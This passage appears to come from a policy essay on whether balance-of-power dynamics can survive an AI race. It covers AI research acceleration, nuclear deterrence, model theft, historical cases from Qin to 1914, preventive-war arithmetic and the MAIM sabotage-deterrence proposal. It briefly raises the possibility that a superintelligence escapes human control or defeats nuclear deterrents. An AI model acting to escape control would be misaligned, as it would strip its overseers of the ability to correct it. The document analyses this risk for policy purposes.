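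A minimum doubling time would prevent infinite growth, but it might not preserve the balance of power. With steady growth, the leader's advantage is 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time. If the minimum is one month, a four-month lag eventually gives the leader a 16-fold advantage. If it is half a month, the advantage reaches 256-fold. The rival catches up only when the leader gets close to a limit, and by then the leader has had four months to use its advantage.

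These levels do not measure military power. Ord points out that progress in computer chess looks linear on the usual rating scale but exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A ninefold advantage on some scale of AI capability might let a state break into every enemy network, or it might make little difference in war. The illustration shows only that a gap measured in months can badly understate a gap in capability.

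### Is AI research accelerating itself?

METR's report is the strongest evidence that this kind of acceleration has begun. Its central estimate was that Anthropic was making two years of progress in one, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and it attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. It also found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI speeds up the development of better AI.)

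OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for another laboratory. Between March and October, the estimated share of research tasks that AI agents could finish on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents still failed at most of the longer tasks, and their success depended heavily on the type of work. They completed 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

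There are reasons to be careful with METR's estimate. It covers the kinds of task that are easy to measure, and outsiders can't check most of the reasoning about the cause. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to go public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company in that position benefits if its progress seems to be speeding up, though none of this shows that METR was wrong.

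A more basic problem is that AI progress that speeds up does not necessarily keep accelerating. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when progress would accelerate with no growth in human labour or computing power. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by E per cent. Progress then accelerates by itself if E is above 1 and gradually fizzles out if E is below 1.

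E has two parts. The first is the direct effect of existing ideas on the search for new ones, which is well below 1 in most industries because good ideas get harder to find. The second is a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Its size is the product of the strengths of these two steps.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate from existing data that E passes 1 if each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the gain per point at roughly 9 per cent for the period since coding agents appeared. They say this figure has been rising and is hugely uncertain, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. Their lead author works at METR, so this is not a dispute between METR and its critics. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives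 a similar threshold by a different method and concludes that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that AI progress has crossed it.

AI has probably sped up AI research at the leading laboratories, but nobody has shown that the acceleration is now self-sustaining. Even a one-time speedup matters for the balance of power. In the illustration, if the doubling time fell once from four months to two, the advantage from a four-month lead would grow from a factor of two to a factor of four. A rival would have to cut its lag to two months to bring that advantage back down to a factor of two.

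### Would nuclear retaliation still work?

A state that can't keep up may still be safe if it has nuclear weapons. James Fearon makes this case in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Before nuclear weapons, a country needed a big army, a big economy or strong allies to protect itself. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not helped it make the Kim regime give up its own.

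Fearon compares wars between great powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the bigger and more skilful side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that has lost the conventional battle can still bid, and it may care more about the outcome than its stronger opponent does. This would still be true if AI made one side's economy ten times larger.

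Fearon thinks AI could undo the nuclear revolution only by making a disarming first strike possible or by providing an almost perfect defence. To carry out such a strike, an attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers in the air and buried stores of weapons, and destroy them all at about the same time. The target could add decoys, or move its submarines into lakes, where enemy forces hunting them can't follow. It could also cut its command systems off from outside networks and protect its radio orders with printed tables of random codes. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into the country the way illegal drugs are.

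Fearon accepts one exception, AI that could control the minds of an enemy's officers or leaders, though he considers this fanciful. Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, are less willing to set limits on what AI could do, since a superintelligence would have powers that people once ascribed to gods. Rendall and colleagues compare anyone who speculates about whether it could defeat a nuclear deterrent to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. They may be right, but the comparison doesn't show how likely such a defeat is. Fearon also argues persuasively that if AI could do anything, nobody could trust even their own government with it, and racing to get it first would make no sense.

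A more practical objection is that Fearon's countermeasures take time. A government can disconnect a computer quickly, but it needs years to build submarines, and in a period of rapid progress it might not know which defence it needs. Some countermeasures are also dangerous. Fearon mentions missiles that no one can contact after launch, and bombs hidden in advance inside an enemy's territory. States could end up with deterrents that still work but are much more likely to go off by accident.

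AI might also make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed without making it reliable. Fearon doubts that leaders would plan such an attack in peacetime. He worries more about a crisis in which each side might fear that the other was about to strike. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that expects much more, including cyberattacks that could completely disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and this belief could be dangerous even if it is wrong.

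Nuclear weapons also protect only what a state would risk a nuclear war to keep. That includes its capital and probably its independence. They may not protect its export markets or satellites, or prevent a long series of small concessions, because none of these losses alone is worth a nuclear war. Fearon's argument is a convincing reason to doubt that AI will soon let anyone conquer China or the United States, but a nuclear power could still lose most of its influence without being conquered.

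### Can a rival copy its way back?

Espionage is another reason to think that balancing may survive. A trained model is a set of files, so a spy can copy in a day what took the owner months to build. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect such theft to make any advantage short-lived. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, suggests that China might let the Americans win the race and then steal the results, confident that it could use them better. Distillation is a weaker form of copying, but it doesn't require stealing the files and may already be narrowing the American lead.

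In the illustration, a rival that stole the leader's model in month 7 would jump from level 1.7 to level 8. To keep up, it would also need the chips and know-how to improve the model as fast as the leader. Without them, two weeks later its model would be half as good as the leader's. This is a serious limit for Chinese developers, who probably have far less compute than American developers.

Copying may also get harder when it matters most. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps to make its AI harder to steal by the time AI doubles the pace of the company's research progress. By METR's central estimate, Anthropic may already have reached that point. A laboratory can stop distillation more simply by keeping its best models for its own use. So copying works well as a balancing mechanism while companies sell access to their newest models, but it would be much less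 dependable during an intelligence explosion.

### From software to weapons

Even a large lead in software takes time to become military power. Fearon points out that even a brilliantly designed drone swarm has to be built in factories, and that an army then has to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones. Mueller assumes that states would need more than a few years after AGI arrives to integrate it into their economies and armed forces. A rival could use those years to copy the technology or find a defence.

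Ferguson argues that, nuclear weapons aside, military power will depend on drone factories, AI, training data and the political ability to use them despite resistance from established interests. The United States leads in AI but is far behind China in drone production. In December 2025 the US defence department was aiming for only 300,000 drones by 2027. Ukraine makes 10,000 to 20,000 a day, so it could match that total in 15 to 30 days. Chinese manufacturers should make 8 to 15 million in 2026.

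But cyberattacks don't need factories, and a state could use a new hacking system the day it finished testing. Existing weapons can improve quickly too. Ferguson reports that Ukrainian drone makers, who work directly with combat units, now update their products in weeks. Production delays also affect both sides, because a trailing state needs factories for its countermeasures just as the leader needs them for its weapons.

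On balance, the delay in turning AI advances into military power gives rivals valuable time in conventional war but very little in cyber conflict. They would also have less time if AI could design and run factories. Fearon expects the most important military effects to come from a country using AI to make its defence industry far more efficient than any other's.

### Three stages of failure

Balancing has not yet failed. In late 2026, neither the United States nor China can dominate the other, and each has nuclear weapons that the other can't reliably destroy. But balancing could fail in three stages, and an agreement would serve a different purpose in each.

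When governments first fear that the balance of power will fail, no country has a decisive advantage yet, but some governments expect a rival to get one. Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. Even if he is wrong, his claim may frighten people in Beijing. They might fear that the United States would use such an advantage to threaten China's survival, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling". The paper warns that governments might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent this.

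An agreement at this stage has to reassure each side with good evidence that the other is not about to take a large lead, and give early warning if that changes. Ord suggests requiring laboratories to report how long their rounds of improvement take, which would be more useful to a worried rival than a count of chips. Agreeing at this stage also requires the smallest concessions, since neither side has a large lead to give up.

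The balance of power is failing when one state is pulling ahead faster than the others can respond, although they could still stop it. At this stage, an agreement has very little time to interrupt the process. In the illustration, a freeze by both sides would leave the leader at twice the rival's level in month 4 but almost nine times its level in month 7.5, so the rival would probably refuse the later freeze. If only the leader stopped, the rival could catch up in four months, but the leader would have to accept this while it was winning. Negotiators could hardly settle such terms within a few weeks, so the parties would need to agree in advance on the terms and on the signs that would bring them into force.

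The leader might instead keep its lead and promise to leave its rivals' deterrents alone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* distinguishes guarantees of this kind, which protect a state's sovereignty, from guarantees that the balance of power won't change much. A leader would accept a sovereignty guarantee more readily because it could keep growing, but its rivals would find the guarantee harder to believe because they would have to trust a state that was getting stronger every week.

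Dominance is complete when other states can no longer stop the leading state or punish it for breaking its word. Demonstrating Restraint defines a decisive advantage as one that its holder can also sustain indefinitely, so they would have no later chance to restore the balance. An agreement would then have to protect the weak from a power they can't resist, as a constitution does. It could hold only if something inside the dominant state restrained its leaders, such as courts, divided control of the AI, or limits engineers had built into the AI beforehand.

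If Fearon is right, well-armed nuclear powers will never face this stage. But more than 180 countries have no nuclear weapons, and those without a nuclear-armed ally could face it much sooner. An agreement that protected only the American and Chinese deterrents would not help those countries.

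## Historical systems that lost their balance

Most theories of the balance of power come from Europe, where for centuries rival states kept any one state from conquering the whole continent. But in ancient China and the ancient Mediterranean, one state in each region eventually ruled almost all the others. The claim that balancing would normally limit the danger depends on how common such outcomes are.

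A balance of power can break down in two ways. One state may come to dominate the rest, or most of the great powers may go to war with each other. Rome came to dominate the Greek world through a series of separate wars, while the First World War drew in all of Europe's great powers and left none of them dominant. An agreement that guards against one outcome may do little to prevent the other.

### A test outside Europe

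*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined whether international systems in general tend towards balance. Its eight case studies span more than 2,000 years and cover Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek city-states facing Persia, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, East Asia from 1300 to 1900 and the rise of Rome, which has two chapters in the book version, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007). The book leaves out modern Europe because scholars built the theory from European evidence, and more of the same evidence can't show that it applies anywhere else.

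The authors count a system as balanced if it has two or more great powers. They define hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy, and then ask how much of the system that control covers. They class a system as hierarchical if one state dominates most of it politically and militarily. Requiring control of the whole system would be useless, because even the Roman Empire had neighbours it didn't control, such as the Parthians.

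They define balancing more narrowly than in everyday use. A state balances only when it acts to check the power that might come to dominate everyone. If it joins that power to defeat a local enemy, it is bandwagoning, however dangerous the local enemy may be. Internal balancing also counts if it is a response to the would-be hegemon. They looked at how states behaved as well as how each system ended, so they would notice if states had balanced as the theory predicts but still lost.

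Hegemony repeatedly emerged in historical systems. Wohlforth and his co-authors concluded that the evidence contradicts any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance. They also concluded that recent versions of balance-of-power theory leave out the factors that best explain why some systems stay balanced and others don't.

Kaufman and colleagues describe several such factors. Buck-passing is tempting because stopping a would-be hegemon benefits every other state, including those that do not help. Several states may look dangerous at once, and weakening one then helps another. Copying a rival's reforms can also mean taking privileges away from powerful people at home, who resist.

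Two other factors concern the system as a whole. The first is whether a conqueror can govern the people it conquers well enough to tax and conscript them. If it can, each victory makes the next one easier, so much depends on administrative skill, which rarely features in theories of alliances. The second is the arrival of new powers from outside. Russia and the United States both entered European politics from its edges and helped to stop states at its centre from taking over.

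### How much the test proves

*The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2009) criticizes the study, whose authors replied in the same journal. Whether history refutes the theory depends largely on which version is being tested. A single empire that lasts for centuries is enough to refute the prediction that systems always return to balance. The claim that states feel pressure to resist a dominant power is much harder to refute, because a state can feel the pressure and still act too late.

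In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon (2009) reviewed four books and found strong grounds for rejecting the idea that international relations naturally tend toward balance. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, he explains that a weak version of the theory might survive, but only if we separate the pressures Waltz described from his predictions about where whole systems end up. Under the weak version, we would expect China to try to keep up with the United States in AI, but not necessarily to succeed.

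Frequent hegemony is also compatible with balancing that works most of the time. Suppose, hypothetically, that a balanced system has a 5 per cent chance of falling to one state in any decade. Its chance of lasting 43 decades, roughly the lifetime of the ancient Chinese system, is then 11 per cent. The long record therefore shows that balancing rarely lasts forever, which is less worrying if the dangerous period for AI is a decade or two.

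The four cases below were also selected because their balance broke down, so they can't show how often balancing fails. They leave out the Cold War, for example, in which neither side came to dominate and the two never fought directly. To guard against unusual cases, Kaufman and colleagues also drew on a larger dataset covering most of known international history. Another partial remedy is to compare a successful conqueror with those who failed in the same system, and ancient China had many.

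### Qin and the Warring States

Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* compares China from 656 to 221 BCE with Europe from 1495 to 1815. For some three centuries, the Chinese states behaved much as Waltz's balance-of-power theory would predict. An alliance led by Qi checked Chu in 656 BCE, and later bids for supremacy by Jin, Wu, Wei and Qi itself also failed. Then Qin, a western state once weaker than the other great powers, conquered its six remaining rivals.

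Qin's internal reforms upset the balance of power. From 356 BCE, Qin replaced its nobles with officials chosen on merit, who governed through a hierarchy reaching down to individual households. It gave land to all registered men, taxed almost everything they produced above subsistence, and conscripted them. Soldiers earned land and honours for victories and faced torture or death for desertion. Qin took most of these reforms from earlier would-be conquerors, especially Wei, and carried them out more thoroughly. Waltz expected this kind of copying to preserve the balance, but it made Qin strong enough to end it.

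Hui counts wars involving at least one great power. Before the reforms, Qin started 11 of 161 such wars, or 7 per cent. Afterwards it started 51 of 95, or 54 per cent, and won 47 of those. Its victims formed alliances against it only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of them, and the other three beat it but didn't do enough damage to stop its rise.

The other six states were busy fighting one another in 27 of the 95 wars. They also misjudged the threat from Qin. Qi looked at least as threatening as Qin until about 288 BCE, and Qin encouraged the others to unite against Qi. Their alliance crushed Qi in 284. That left Qin as the obvious threat, but by then every possible opponent except Zhao had suffered badly. Zhao still agreed to a truce in 279 that freed Qin to invade Chu, and fought only when Qin attacked it in 262.

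Qin killed defeated soldiers in large numbers so that the losers couldn't recover, and by 257 BCE it held about half the territory in the system. Rivals who wanted to copy its reforms by then no longer had the means. Qin's victory still wasn't inevitable. Ten years later an allied army under a single commander drove Qin back to the Yellow River. Qin then bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the commander wanted the throne, the king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

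The most substantial peace agreement came much earlier, in 546 BCE, when Jin and Chu ended a long contest that neither could win. It did not restrain Wu, a rising neighbour that captured Chu's capital 40 years later. A bargain between today's two AI leaders would face the same danger if a third developer could catch up while they held back.

Qin made promises to trap its rivals. In 341 BCE its commander invited Wei's commander to peace talks and took him prisoner. In 312 Qin offered Chu 600 li of territory (a li is about half a kilometre) if it would abandon its alliance with Qi. Chu did so, but Qin handed over only six. Chu had given up its ally before receiving anything, so it had no way to enforce the bargain. Chu would have lost much less if both sides had acted simultaneously or in small steps that each could reverse.

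Hui rejects the idea that geography or a shared culture made China easy to unite, pointing out that mountains and great rivers divided its states as well. *Balancing in Ancient China* also finds efforts to balance in both China and Europe, and attributes the different outcomes to Qin's strategies. But China and Europe differed in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate one cause. Hui does show convincingly that a determined state can defeat balancing by taking its rivals one at a time.

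### Rome and the Greek kingdoms

Three large kingdoms dominated the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BCE: Macedon, the Seleucid empire in Asia, and Ptolemaic Egypt. The historian Arthur Eckstein, who covers this period in Kaufman and colleagues' book and in *Mediterranean Anarchy, Interstate War, and the Rise of Rome* (2006), traces the crisis among them to Egypt's sudden weakness after a small child inherited its throne in 204 BCE. According to ancient writers, Philip V of Macedon and the Seleucid king Antiochus III then secretly agreed to divide Egypt's possessions. Some historians doubt the pact existed, but both kings certainly attacked Ptolemaic territory.

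The smaller Greek states balanced against Philip V of Macedon. Rhodes and Pergamum fought him at sea and sent envoys to Rome, which had just defeated Carthage. Rome beat Philip in 197 BCE and withdrew its troops three years later, so asking for its help must have seemed a good decision. Kaufman and colleagues describe the general danger that a state may side with a stronger but more distant power against a nearer one, and help the distant power overcome its main rival.

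The big kingdoms did not join forces against Rome in time. Antiochus stayed out while Rome defeated Philip, and Philip later helped the Roman army on its way to Asia to fight Antiochus. Rome then defeated Philip's son and abolished the Macedonian monarchy in 168 BCE. In the same year, a Roman envoy ordered a Seleucid king to leave Egypt, drew a circle around him in the sand and told him to answer before he stepped out of it, and the king agreed to leave.

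Scholars disagree about what made Rome different. William Harris, in *War and Imperialism in Republican Rome* (1979), emphasized its exceptional eagerness for war. Eckstein replies that Rome's rivals were just as warlike, and that its advantage came from turning defeated peoples into allies and citizens, which gave it enormous reserves of soldiers. On either account, Rome could replace whole armies, while a single lost battle could ruin a Greek kingdom.

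The treaties of the period did little to preserve the balance. A peace between Rome and Macedon in 205 BCE lasted five years. The settlement of 188 BCE expelled Antiochus from most of what is now Turkey and limited his navy, but put no limits on Rome. It gave much of the land to Pergamum and Rhodes as a reward for helping Rome, which would soon control them both. When Rhodes later tried to mediate between Rome and Macedon, Rome punished it by taking away its share of the land.

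### Napoleon and the Concert of Europe

Napoleon's attempt to dominate Europe led to a general war and failed. Hui argues that France came close because the Revolution had brought reforms like Qin's, including mass conscription, national taxation and promotion on merit. For centuries before, European rulers had relied on mercenaries, loans and the sale of public offices. These methods raised armies quickly but left governments close to bankruptcy, so even the winners of wars could seldom hold what they took. In her view, Europe stayed divided partly because its would-be conquerors were badly organised.

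Balancing against France was slow and often halfhearted. Prussia made a separate peace in 1795, Austria did so in 1797, and Russia became Napoleon's partner in 1807. Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia did not firmly promise to keep fighting together until the Treaty of Chaumont in 1814, after Napoleon had already lost an army in Russia. Under the treaty, Austria, Prussia and Russia were each to supply 150,000 men, and Britain was also to pay subsidies.

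The political scientist John Vasquez concludes that overexpansion, rather than balancing, defeated Napoleon. Hui answers that anyone who wants to rule a whole system must eventually attack neutrals and allies, so overreach alone can't explain why Napoleon failed and Qin succeeded. She points to Napoleon's dependence on allies, who supplied about half of the 600,000 troops he sent into Russia in 1812. Qin raised an army of the same size against Chu entirely from its own population. Napoleon lost much of his strength when his allies deserted him.

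Revolutionary France's methods were also so new that they alarmed other states, and Britain had the money to keep bringing those states back into the war. Qin's reforms had only improved on what its neighbours were already doing, so for decades Qin did not seem unusually dangerous.

The victors then made the most successful agreement in any of these four cases. In 1815 Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia agreed to meet regularly on matters of common concern, and they admitted France as an equal in 1818. This became known as the Concert of Europe. It had no inspectors or permanent staff. The powers were supposed to consult before changing borders and not humiliate one another. When Belgium revolted against Dutch rule in 1830, they met in London and eventually guaranteed the new country's neutrality. No two great powers fought each other from 1815 until Britain and France entered the Crimean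 War in 1854.

Scholars still disagree about how much credit the Concert deserves for this peace. Paul Schroeder argued in *The Transformation of European Politics, 1763–1848* (1994) that statesmen had learned from the previous century's disasters and replaced competitive balancing with shared rules, under the fairly benign leadership of Britain and Russia. Enno Kraehe, another historian, saw a balance of power between those two states. Jervis called the early Concert a security regime, in which each state held back because it expected the others to do so. He thought its strong form lasted only until about 1823, and Hui also dates its decay from the 1820s.

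If Schroeder is right, an agreement can change how rivals behave, but if Kraehe is right, the Concert mostly reflected a distribution of power that would have discouraged war anyway. It is hard to tell who is right because the new rules, the new borders and general exhaustion all arrived at once. But the Belgian settlement suggests that regular consultation helped, since the crisis could easily have become a war over French influence in the Low Countries. The Concert's members also had an advantage over AI rivals, because they had just been through more than 20 years of war and knew from experience what unrestrained competition would bring.

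### The breakdown of 1914

Russia's recovery did more than anything else to upset the European balance before 1914. Japan had beaten Russia in 1905 and left it too weak to threaten anyone for several years. By 1914 Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army about 40 percent by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would carry it to the German border faster. Germany's war plan relied on defeating France before Russia could mobilise. Each new railway made that plan less likely to work, and some German generals argued that it would be better to fight sooner rather than later.

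By then the better-known naval race had become less important. Britain had kept its lead in battleships, and from 1912 Germany put more of its money into the army. David Herrmann's *The Arming of Europe and the Making of the First World War* (1996) identifies the main danger as the land race that followed, in which Germany, France and Russia enlarged their armies in response to one another.

In 1914, Germany and Austria-Hungary faced France and Russia, with Britain leaning towards the latter. The two sides were close enough in strength to fight for four years, so balancing had not failed as it did against Qin. But neither side could safely lose an ally, so states followed their allies into war. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder call this chain-ganging, after prisoners chained together. They argue that leaders do it when they expect the attacker to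 win quickly, because waiting to see whether an ally survives would be too risky, and that leaders who think defence is strong are more likely to hang back and let others do the fighting.

Some alliances were more rigid than others. Italy belonged to the German-led alliance but at first stayed neutral, then joined the other side in 1915. Britain had left its intentions so unclear that German leaders could hope it would stay out. A looser alliance between Austria-Hungary and Germany might have kept a Balkan quarrel local, and a firmer British promise to France might have deterred Germany.

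Governments did try to reach agreements. Britain and Germany discussed limiting their fleets, but Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality that Britain would not give. Ambassadors meeting in London in 1912 and 1913 kept the Balkan wars from spreading, much as the Concert might have done. On 26 July 1914, Britain proposed a similar conference, but Germany refused. Only 12 days passed between Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia and Britain's entry into the war. The old guarantee of Belgian neutrality failed to deter the German invasion, but it gave Britain its formal reason for fighting.

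After a century with the archives, historians still disagree about the motives behind the First World War. Fritz Fischer's *Germany's Aims in the First World War*, first published in German in 1961, argues that German leaders wanted to dominate Europe. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility much more widely. If Fischer is right, reassurance would have achieved little, but if Clark is right, slower mobilisation and a conference might have prevented the war.

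### What carries over to AI

Conquest was slow in the ancient cases. Qin took 135 years to get from its first reforms to its final victory, and its neighbours still responded too late. AI could give rivals much less time. But slowness also helped Qin, because small gains raised little alarm, whereas France's sudden transformation provoked stronger resistance. A dramatic AI breakthrough might therefore unite other states faster than steady progress would, if they knew about it. A secret breakthrough would raise as little alarm as Qin's small gains did and leave rivals far less time to respond.

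The small number of leading AI powers removes some causes of failure, since neither China nor the United States can rely on a third power of equal strength to check the other. Divide-and-conquer would matter mostly among the countries that supply chips and chip-making machines, since a few of them could weaken a coalition by selling to the other side. Outside powers such as Russia and the United States could rescue the European balance, but AI competition is already worldwide, so no comparable power remains outside it to step in.

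Nuclear weapons are the greatest difference between these historical systems and today's. Macedon lost its independence after a single battle and could not retaliate against Rome. If nuclear deterrents survive the arrival of advanced AI, China and the United States are safe from Macedon's fate, and the breakdown of 1914 is the better warning. Qin and Rome are closer comparisons only for countries without nuclear deterrents, or if AI can defeat those deterrents.

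The four cases also offer little precedent for what an AI agreement would need to do. Their successful agreements settled borders, neutrality or how to consult in a crisis. The treaties that limited arms were imposed on defeated states. None of these agreements restrained the growth of a state that was about to pull ahead, and nobody seriously proposed to stop Russia from building railways. An AI agreement would have to restrain this kind of growth inside the leading powers while that growth was still making them richer.

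No ruler in these cases had to fear that a weapon would pursue goals of its own. The nearest comparison is mercenaries, who, as Hui describes, mutinied when their pay was late and whose commanders sometimes surrendered to the enemy. European kings knew this risk, but it did not stop them from hiring mercenaries for centuries. However, a mercenary army could not make itself more intelligent, and a king who lost control of one could usually pay it off or hire another. Losing control of a superintelligence might be permanent, which gives rivals in AI a reason for restraint that Qin and Rome did not have.

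## Preventive attack and deterrence by sabotage

In 1914 some German generals wanted to fight before Russia's railways and larger army were ready. They were arguing for a preventive attack, which a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. A pre-emptive attack responds to an enemy attack that seems about to happen, though writers on AI often use the two words interchangeably. A state falling behind in AI could reason as the generals did, and its first target might be a data centre.

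The threat of such attacks might also keep the peace. If rivals were sure to wreck any project that came close to a decisive advantage, governments would have little reason to start one and might not need a treaty to restrain them.

### Why a promise of moderation is not enough

War is so destructive that some settlement is nearly always better for both sides than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why sensible governments sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is the commitment problem: a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its power later. The problem arises if its rival expects it to reopen any bargain once it can, even if the rival doesn't think it malicious. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of war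 that look unrelated.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 in each period. Each values the next period at 0.9 times the present one, so the whole stream (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) is worth 10. The declining state's probability of winning a war is 0.5 today but only 0.1 next period. The winner takes everything from then on, and fighting reduces the declining state's payoff by 1.5.

Attacking today is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1.5 = 3.5 to the declining state. The rising state can offer it at most everything at stake in the present period, which is worth 1. From the next period on, fighting would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1.5 = −0.5 to the declining state. It would then rather accept nothing than fight, so the rising state would have no reason to give it anything. The best peaceful offer is therefore worth about 1, which is less than 3.5, so the declining state attacks.

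If the rising state also loses 1.5 by fighting, each state expects 3.5 from war, so both would do better with a permanent split of 4 to 6. The rising state might sincerely promise that split, but one period later it could take all 10 without a fight, and its next government may not feel bound by the promise.

If war costs 6, as nuclear war might, attacking is worth −1 and the declining state waits, even though it expects to lose almost everything. It attacks only if war costs less than 4. Its choice then depends largely on whether leaders think they can keep a war small, and Katzke and Futerman suggest that a rival might think it could contain a limited attack on AI facilities. Suppose a limited war costs 1.5 and a nuclear war costs 100, which is probably more realistic than 6. With the same chance of winning, the declining state attacks only if it thinks the risk of escalation is below about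 2.5 per cent.

A slower shift in power would also prevent the war. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.43, peace would be worth slightly more to it than attacking. A promise to slow down is easier to trust than a promise to be kind later, because the other side can check whether the promise is being kept while that side is still strong enough to respond. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might itself help states make binding commitments, but this would come too late for a state deciding whether to attack before AGI exists.

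### How likely is a preventive war over AI?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), researchers at the American research organisation RAND, worked through three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

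The numerical example suggests a reason for this. A state that already has AGI might have a 90% chance of winning a war today, but only a 50% chance once its rival has caught up.

| Who considers attacking | Chance of winning, now and later | Cost of war | Value of attacking | Best peaceful offer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state about to fall behind | 0.5, then 0.1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1 | Attack |
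| A state about to fall behind | 0.5, then 0.1 | 6 | −1 | 1 | Wait |
| A state about to lose its monopoly | 0.9, then 0.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 4.15 | Attack |
| A state about to lose its monopoly | 0.9, then 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Attack |

The monopolist attacks at any cost below 8, twice the other state's limit, because it fights from a stronger position. It also knows what AGI can do, while a state that attacks beforehand relies on a forecast. So an agreement that only keeps trailing states from striking the leader would not address an attack by the monopolist, which may be the greater danger.

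Nuclear history also suggests caution. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

A government may attack without being certain that power will shift. In the example with a war cost of 1.5, suppose the state can still count on 3.5 from next period if no shift occurs. It attacks if it sees more than about a one-in-five chance of the shift. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a similar pattern in RAND exercises about a sudden AGI breakthrough. Participants who expected a first-mover advantage from AGI wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

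Discussing the RAND work in *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) points out that war becomes more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI, so it could be dangerous for government advisers to explain the technology to them. He doesn't think this means advisers should stay silent. Leaders who found out suddenly, in the middle of a crisis, would have much less time to set up inspections or talk to one another.

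### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose turning this impulse to attack into a system of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under their system, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They consider this close to what states would do anyway and want governments to make it more orderly.

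The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can devastate the other even after suffering a first strike. But while nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, under MAIM states threaten to stop a project before it is finished, which strategists call deterrence by denial. The threatened measures escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and wider hostilities.

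MAIM can restrain a race only if rivals can detect a bid for dominance, sabotage can stop it, governments believe the threat, and any fighting stays limited. Critics have disputed all four premises.

### Seeing a bid for dominance

A deterrent threat needs a red line, a step that triggers the response. Hendrycks's main example is an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AIs do AI research with no human involvement. He expects it to take months and be noticeable from outside. For now, the facilities are hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that the leading data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that their owners can't easily put them underground.

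David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), replies that this red line comes about as late as possible. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI.) Research also becomes automated gradually. OpenAI's estimate of the share of short research tasks its agents could finish alone doubled between March and October 2026, and it is hard to say when a rival should have attacked. A model built to help ordinary programmers will also be better at AI research, and its abilities can keep growing after training in ways its developers did not foresee.

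Abecassis also finds the proposal circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors say the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish a breach it can't detect, and it would need inspections to detect one. It could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as non-AI assets, but that is much closer to blackmail.

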